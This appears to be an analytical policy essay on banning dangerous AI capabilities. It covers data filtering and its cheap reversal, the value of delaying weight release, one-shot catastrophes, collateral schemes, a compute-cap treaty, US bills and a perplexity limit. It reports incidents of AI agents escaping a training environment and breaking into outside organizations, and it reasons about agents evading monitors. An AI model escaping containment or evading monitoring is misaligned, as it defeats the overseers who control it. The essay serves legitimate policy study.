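Developers get better results by acting before the model learns the material. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (one that has completed the main stage of training) has acquired it. The paper cites an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data was ten times as resistant to retraining as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

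That resistance is still cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from AISI and elsewhere, report that they trained models to predict the properties of proteins and left all viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but largely spared their other abilities. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80 in chip time. The team also calculated that undoing the filtering of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model trained by other researchers would cost less than $100.

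These prices assume that the attacker has the missing data and knows how to retrain a model. If little information on a subject is public, finding the data may be a much bigger obstacle than paying for the chips.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a stronger method, which repeatedly suppresses the unwanted knowledge while the model learns everything else. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The table shows how much medical text it took for a model with about one billion parameters to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

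| What the developer had done | Text needed to restore the knowledge | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered the training data | 0.10 million tokens | One novel |
| Filtered the data, then used unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | One and a half novels |
| Filtered the data and suppressed the knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens | Twenty novels |

Twenty novels' worth of text is about a hundredth of one percent of the model's original training text. The method makes the removal harder to undo, but not prohibitively hard. The trend with model size is more encouraging, since suppression was three times as resistant as filtering in the smallest model tested and 20 times as resistant in the largest. All these models were tiny compared with Kimi K3, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to models of that size.

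The available remedies depend on when the developer discovers the problem. A developer who knows before training that a skill is forbidden can filter the data and suppress the knowledge as the model learns. A developer who finds the skill only when testing the finished model must either retrain it or rely on the weakest methods. Late discovery matters less for a hosted model, because outsiders cannot freely retrain it, and having the model refuse requests may be enough as long as the weights stay secret.

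### Discoveries that stay known

A developer can delete a model but cannot make people forget what they have learned from it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

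The two companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

None of this makes the findings unknown again, and neither would deleting the models, because the researchers would still remember what they had found. Other researchers now know from the announcement alone that there is something to look for. If two companies could make such discoveries separately, a third probably can.

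Secrecy can only provide time to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now. They now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it will not protect messages that someone intercepted and stored before the change.

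Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Publication was as irreversible as it would have been in December, but neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could let other cryptographers check and build on the work at little risk.

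In the December case, the companies made the discoveries while checking what their models could do. A regulator enforcing a ban on codebreaking ability would need similar tests, and a successful test could produce dangerous knowledge before anyone had decided whether the model was legal. Testers could avoid this by asking the model to rediscover weaknesses that are already public, but the model might reproduce them from its training data.

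### The value of keeping options open

When only some steps are irreversible, a decision-maker has a reason to delay those until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), an economics paper about whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot restore a wilderness it has developed. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for a government that is indifferent to risk, if the government may learn in the meantime how valuable the wilderness is.

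The argument also applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings society $1 billion of benefits in the first year. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and brings another $10 billion in the second year, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does $30 billion of damage that year. Tests will show which it is by the end of the first year.

| Choice | Expected value, in billions of dollars |
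|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 3 |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Keep the model in-house for a year, then publish only if it is harmless | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Offer it as a hosted service for a year, then publish only if it is harmless | 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 |

Waiting a year is worth $8 billion, compared with $3 billion for publishing now and nothing for a permanent ban. Waiting gives up $1 billion of early benefits but avoids an expected loss of $6 billion. A government that compared only publishing now with a permanent ban would allow publication. If the publisher could recall the weights after a year, publishing now would be worth $9 billion and there would be no reason to wait.

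Waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the tests revealed nothing, the government would face the same gamble a year later, now worth only 2, and would have lost the first year's benefits. But the tests do not have to be very good. If they never flag a harmless model as dangerous, waiting is better than publishing now as long as they identify more than one in six of the dangerous models.

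A rival could also make waiting pointless. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, there is a chance r that another developer publishes an equivalent one in the second year and causes the same damage. The value of waiting is then 8 − 6r, which falls below 3 only if r is more than five in six. When developers are a few months apart, r may well be high, which is an argument for an agreement that binds several of them.

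Hosting does best in the example because it brings the first year's benefits and still lets the company withdraw access. The example assumes that no damage occurs in the first year and that nobody steals the weights. Damage or theft would reduce hosting's advantage. A company can also open access in steps. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but at first limited its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could later give more people access to those capabilities, or take it away from the testers.

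Arrow and Fisher concluded that the lost option counts against an irreversible step, not that such steps are always wrong. If publication brought $7 billion in the first year instead of $1 billion, and hosting could not provide those benefits, publishing now would be worth $9 billion and waiting $8 billion.

### What an early ban can cost

A government can in principle lift a ban at any time. The US government withdrew its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, 2026, 18 days after issuing it, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch,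 the government could not have suspended access to the models.

The evidence for the order may have been thin. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right, the order did very little for safety, and lifting it did not restore the almost three weeks of work with the models that customers had lost.

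Longer bans can do more lasting damage. If a ban delays a medical discovery by a year, lifting it does not help the patients who died during that year. A treaty is also harder to undo than an executive order, because the parties have to agree to change it, and any country that benefits from the ban may refuse.

A ban can leave people less safe. If governments had forbidden models capable of advanced cryptographic research, Anthropic and OpenAI might not have found the weaknesses they announced in December, and a less friendly government might have found them first. The companies say they test for these abilities partly to give defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies profit from being allowed to do this research, but their argument is sound if someone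 else would have made the discoveries anyway, though weaker if no other developer was close.

Some supporters of red lines also worry about acting too soon. In 2019, OpenAI was afraid to release the weights of its language model GPT-2. One supporter of the Global Call thinks caution was reasonable at the time, but that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Such a ban would have forbidden every chatbot people use today. False alarms like this could also make governments slower to believe the next warning. The same supporter still wants governments to draw the lines before any point of no return, and does not expect a large accident to happen first as a warning.

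AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can get the timing right. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

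One worry was that a threshold precise enough to enforce may have little to do with the danger. A regulator can check whether a model has passed a certain score, but the score may not indicate whether AI research is about to accelerate out of control. A researcher at a leading company thought developers might reach a near-term threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". By then, the ban would have blocked useful progress. Another interviewee also worried that a line could be set too late to be useful when people need it. Others doubted that governments could verify compliance without unacceptable surveillance.

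Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some through personal contacts and deliberately looking for dissenting views, so the researchers they interviewed were not a random sample. The interviews took place before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and that response could be milder than a prohibition.

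Almost all interviewees supported measures to make AI development more transparent, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their own research and more information about models that companies use only internally. A government could drop a reporting rule with little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, and the reports could provide the information that makes waiting worthwhile. But a reporting rule alone would not stop a developer from publishing its model's weights while the government was still reading the reports.

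## Bans on catastrophes that can happen only once

After most harms, governments can punish whoever was responsible, repair some of the damage and try to prevent a repeat. A one-shot harm is one whose first occurrence leaves no adequate chance to do any of this. The case for banning an earlier step has four parts, each with its own assumption:

1. Enforcement after a harm works by punishing, repairing and learning. This assumes that nothing else, such as a shared taboo, holds people back.
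2. A one-shot harm makes all three impossible. This assumes that nobody could punish the violator afterwards, that the damage is permanent, and that no similar case would follow in which to apply the lesson.
3. A ban that authorities enforce only after the harm therefore cannot prevent a one-shot harm. This assumes that the threat of punishment deters nobody beforehand.
4. The ban must therefore take effect at a precursor. This assumes that the harm has a precursor, and that someone can observe it early enough to respond.

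Even if every assumption holds, the argument shows only where a ban must apply to be effective, not whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

A ban on self-replication should be worded to cover the ability to replicate, as the Global Call's version is. If it covered only the act, a system would not breach it until it had made its first unauthorized copy, which is too late if nobody can shut the copy down.

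### Which harms can happen only once

The argument for detecting violations before harm is strongest for permanent loss of control over AI. If AI systems could stop people from correcting them or shutting them down, no court could punish anyone and nobody could undo the loss. Large training runs are an observable precursor, but nobody knows which run would be the dangerous one.

An engineered pandemic fits this category slightly less well, because survivors could learn from it. But COVID-19 shows that the lessons could come too late for millions of people. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have died, even though scientists developed vaccines within a year. Investigators still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or a laboratory. A deliberate release might be just as hard to trace, which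 would make punishment unlikely. The precursors include AI models that could guide someone through the laboratory work, as well as orders for custom-made DNA.

A large cyberattack only partly meets the conditions. Investigators can sometimes name a culprit, as the FBI did after the Binance theft. Companies can usually restore their systems, and other potential victims can fix the same flaw. Some of the damage would still be permanent if, for example, patients died while a hospital's computers were down. An attack on several countries' power grids at once would come closer to a one-shot harm. For ordinary intrusions, punishment and repair remain possible, so supporters of an early ban have to show that it would work better.

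### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against the argument, because they suggest that threats can deter even a harm that can happen only once. A large nuclear war would leave little to repair and few people to learn from it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the main thing restraining them is the threat of retaliation after an attack. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

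Restrictions on precursors deserve some of the credit, since treaties and inspections have limited the number of nuclear states. If each actor able to cause a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years would be about 4% with nine actors and more than 99% with 1,000. Few organizations can train the most capable AI models today, so the number of actors matters less for superintelligence than for a pandemic, which someone might start with a downloaded model and a small laboratory.

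Nuclear deterrence also depends on retaliation that survives the first strike. A state can expect to survive if it holds back, but if it destroys its enemy's cities, the enemy's submarines can still fire missiles at it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. Holding back doesn't protect a developer in that race, because it would suffer just as much if its rival's system went wrong.

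The 81 years without nuclear use are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. If the chance of use had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting through that period without it. At 3% a year, the chance of getting through would have been about 8%.

Several of those years included near misses. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single switch kept one of them from exploding, according to one official analysis. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

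No threat of retaliation could have made that switch more reliable, because threats influence only what people choose to do. This is the most important difference for AI, because no developer wants to lose control of its own system, so any loss of control would almost certainly be an accident. The nuclear record shows that threats can prevent some one-shot harms, but it supports relying on them only when a few identifiable governments would have to cause the harm deliberately and would expect to suffer for it.

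### Charging the penalty before release

Liability after a catastrophe fails if the company can't pay the damages, and after the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to collect them. Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before releasing an AGI. The developer would get the money back after a safe release, but would forfeit it by releasing the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed.

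Tan tests the idea in a model of a race between two players. Launching first costs I and succeeds with probability π, which brings a prize V. If the system fails, each player loses D, no matter who launched it. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader does better than the follower whenever πV exceeds I. The catastrophe, D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe does not discourage anyone from launching.

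Suppose launching costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each player $10 trillion.

| Who decides | Smallest prize that justifies launching |
|---|---|
| A developer that expects its rival to launch if it doesn't | $125 billion |
| A developer with no rival | $2.6 trillion |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | $5.1 trillion |

If the prize is worth $1 trillion, each developer will race to launch even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range, between the first two figures, the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger D raises the second figure but not the first.

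Collateral breaks the symmetry because only the leader can lose it. Tan calculates that the collateral must equal 2D, or $20 trillion in the example, to make the leader as cautious as the planner, but concedes that nobody could post that much.

However, in Tan's formula the leader loses the deposit only if the system fails, while under the proposal itself the leader loses it after any uncertified release. If forfeiture is certain, the deposit needs to equal only the expected harm to both players, which is 20% of $20 trillion, or $4 trillion. A fine for a dangerous act has the same advantage over a penalty after harm. No company could post $4 trillion either, but if the chance of failure were 1%, the deposit would be $200 billion. Even a $100 billion deposit, if forfeiture were certain, would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from $125 billion to $250 billion.

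The result depends heavily on assuming that a rival will launch if the developer waits. If both could wait, each would compare a risky launch with no launch, and D would matter again. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes its rival will accelerate.

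Reliable monitoring could make waiting safer by showing each side that the other is still years from launching. Tan expects this to calm the race early on but not near the end, when a side that sees its rival about to finish may rush to launch an unsafe system of its own.

The result also depends on assuming that both players are indifferent to risk, equally capable and equally exposed to the catastrophe, and that the second player gets nothing. The last assumption is extreme for companies that usually copy each other within months. If the loser were guaranteed about 49% of the prize, no collateral would be needed. But the incentive to race is stronger if each developer believes it is the safer one. A developer that gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 79% would launch for any prize, however small, because it thinks going first makes the catastrophe less likely.

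Tan calls the results directional, meaning that more collateral is safer even if the ideal amount is unattainable. A developer may still consider the deposit a fair price for dominating the world. Tan also assumes that some authority can demand the money. A national government could demand it from its own companies, but the United States and China have no custodian that both would obey. The certificate would also be only as reliable as the tests behind it, which can miss dangerous capabilities.

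Liability can still work for a harm that can happen only once if the developer pays the fine before any harm occurs. It works only because the fine is for a precursor, release without certification, and so doesn't depend on the harm.

### A treaty that applies before training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would apply the ban even earlier, at training. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a training run can use.

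| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 spent on further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations but about a week to reach 10^22. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily avoid the approval process, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

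Inspectors would look for undeclared chips and training runs, which they could find months before a dangerous model existed. The researchers want development to stop that early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control every use of it as well as its training.

The draft treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but a biology laboratory that trained an oversized model without permission would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

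The cap would also have prohibited many models that have not caused a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The EU's threshold for mandatory evaluation, 10^25, is ten times the draft's cap. The researchers set the cap low because they consider a limit that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low.

The cap would miss more as training methods improved. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the cap. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

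The draft therefore also bans some research. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is more feasible than it sounds because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a new idea leaves far less evidence than a data center, and a ban on it would also stop harmless work. The drafters themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

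The draft sets a very demanding standard, that superintelligence cannot be allowed to emerge "even once". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The draft still leaves existing AI chips in use, so a state that abandoned the agreement might build a dangerous system quickly. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could give other governments a decade or more to react, but at a much higher cost. The researchers also admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

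### Bills in the US Congress

Several American bills from 2026 would apply later than the draft treaty but before the harm. None has become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Officials would find a dangerous capability after training but before the public had access. This timing works for preventing an engineered pandemic if the main worry is misuse by customers. It works much less well for preventing loss of control, because a model could escape before anyone asked to release it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during tests, which a rule on release would not have covered. Officials might also hold back harmless models while they resolved ambiguous test results.

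The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice problems earlier. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, AI could complete tasks about 14 times as long by then. A stricter limit on growth would also delay harmless improvements, such as better medical software.

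The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Testers could discover such a trait only once a system had it, though possibly long before the system became superintelligent. The main danger is that the list of precursor traits could be too broad. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), makes this objection in its title.

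In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Recursive self-improvement is closer to the feared loss of control, but ordinary programming help from AI also speeds up AI research, so a regulator would have to decide how much of the work people must still do themselves. The regulator would also need access to a company's internal records to check compliance.

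### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that can be applied without knowing which capability is dangerous. The limit is based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and a lower figure means a better model.

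In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for perplexity as a shared measure and publishes OpenAI's figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that new transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what they will be, and expects the current methods of checking models to become less reliable at the same time. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a common limit until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

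A developer can measure loss throughout the first stage of training, so it could stop before reaching the limit. Stopping then, rather than after testing the finished model, could prevent a capability that no tester had thought to look for. But the measurements would have to be frequent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the range from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

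Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

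| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and that much of the 22-point difference between them came from reinforcement learning.

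Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors who read the training code and data would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. Auditors could also give the model extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

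Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit that Anthropic and OpenAI both obeyed might therefore reduce one risk of loss of control while increasing another.

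Comparing companies' models is a further problem, though an easier one. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

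Researchers could also keep improving their training methods while the limit held, so a company that broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives time to improve safety. They would prefer one that also restricts new training methods. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

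The history of such proxies supports using several measures. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason longer before answering. Then in 2026 pretraining sped up again. A law that measured only one kind of progress would have missed the other for a year or more.

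In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without these details, nobody would have to act on a breach, even if developers could measure one.

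### Harmless precursors and unknown probabilities

Every precursor in these proposals also has good uses. Suppose developers want to carry out 1,000 training runs above some threshold. One would cause a disaster, and each of the others would be worth $1 billion to society. Banning them all would cost about $1 trillion, so the ban would be worthwhile only if the disaster would do more harm than that. If inspectors could first clear 900 of the harmless runs, banning the remaining 100 would cost only about $100 billion.

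This favors milder rules at early steps and firm bans later, once inspectors know more. The draft agreement partly follows this pattern by requiring approval for medium-sized training runs and prohibiting only the largest. Another approach is to ban a precursor with few innocent uses. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which the draft cites as a precedent, bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so surgeons and surveyors can still use lasers. An equally narrow precursor for superintelligence is hard to find, because largely the same training makes a model both useful and dangerous.

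The calculation also requires a probability, which nobody can estimate from past cases if the harm has never occurred. For human extinction, the record is also misleading, because any record that people can consult shows no extinctions, however high the risk was. The draft agreement relies instead on opinions that nobody can check against experience. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure.

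One reply is that governments need only a rough idea of the probability of disaster. A ban that costs $1 trillion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the ban would reduce the chance from 10% to 5% should support it, and so should someone who thinks it would reduce the chance from 4% to 2%.

This reasoning, taken too far, would justify almost any ban, since a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any drawback. Supporters of a ban therefore also need evidence that a particular precursor leads to the harm. Tests can provide some of this evidence. If an agent tries to escape in 1 in 1,000 runs and a monitor misses 5% of attempts, about 1 run in 20,000 will end in an unnoticed escape. The true rate could be much higher, because a model capable of escaping may also be good at evading monitors.

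Tan would lean toward caution when the numbers are unknown, arguing that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. The losses are finite, but they are not recoverable for patients who die waiting for a delayed treatment.

### Whether smaller incidents give warning first

Governments could avoid much of this guesswork if a small disaster reliably came before a large one. Suppose small AI disasters occur at random about once a year and catastrophes about once in ten years. The chance that a small one comes first is 10 in 11, or about 91%. If governments then need a year to respond, the chance that they finish before the first catastrophe is about 82%. That is far better than having no warning, but an 18% chance of being too late is very high for a harm that can happen only once. That chance grows if catastrophes become more likely as AI improves.

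To serve as warnings, small disasters must also have the same cause as the large one. Nuclear accidents met this condition. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. Tan likewise expects survivable and unsurvivable AI failures to come from the same underlying misalignment. But a system that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so its first visible failure could be the catastrophe.

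Tan also doubts that a small disaster would slow a race, even if everyone understood it. The disaster might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but D cancels out of the decision to launch. If each player considers itself safer than its rival, such a warning could even make both hurry. In Tan's model, a warning helps only if it leads governments to change what developers gain or lose by going first.

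The incidents of 2026 did serve as warnings inside the companies. In June, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company extended its monitoring, and when an agent escaped a training environment in September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without a law, contrary to the simplest version of Tan's model. But the September escape came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, so what OpenAI learned from that attack was not enough to prevent another incident.

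The incidents revealed a lot about agents that ignore the limits of a test, but almost nothing about other dangers, such as pandemics. They also did little lasting damage, which may have led some people to think such failures are easy to survive.

Governments have responded with investigations, declarations and bills, but they were also reacting to how quickly AI was improving, so it is hard to know how much the incidents contributed. None of these responses yet changes what a developer gains by going first. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could make failures that harm outsiders more expensive for a developer, but only if the developer is able to pay.
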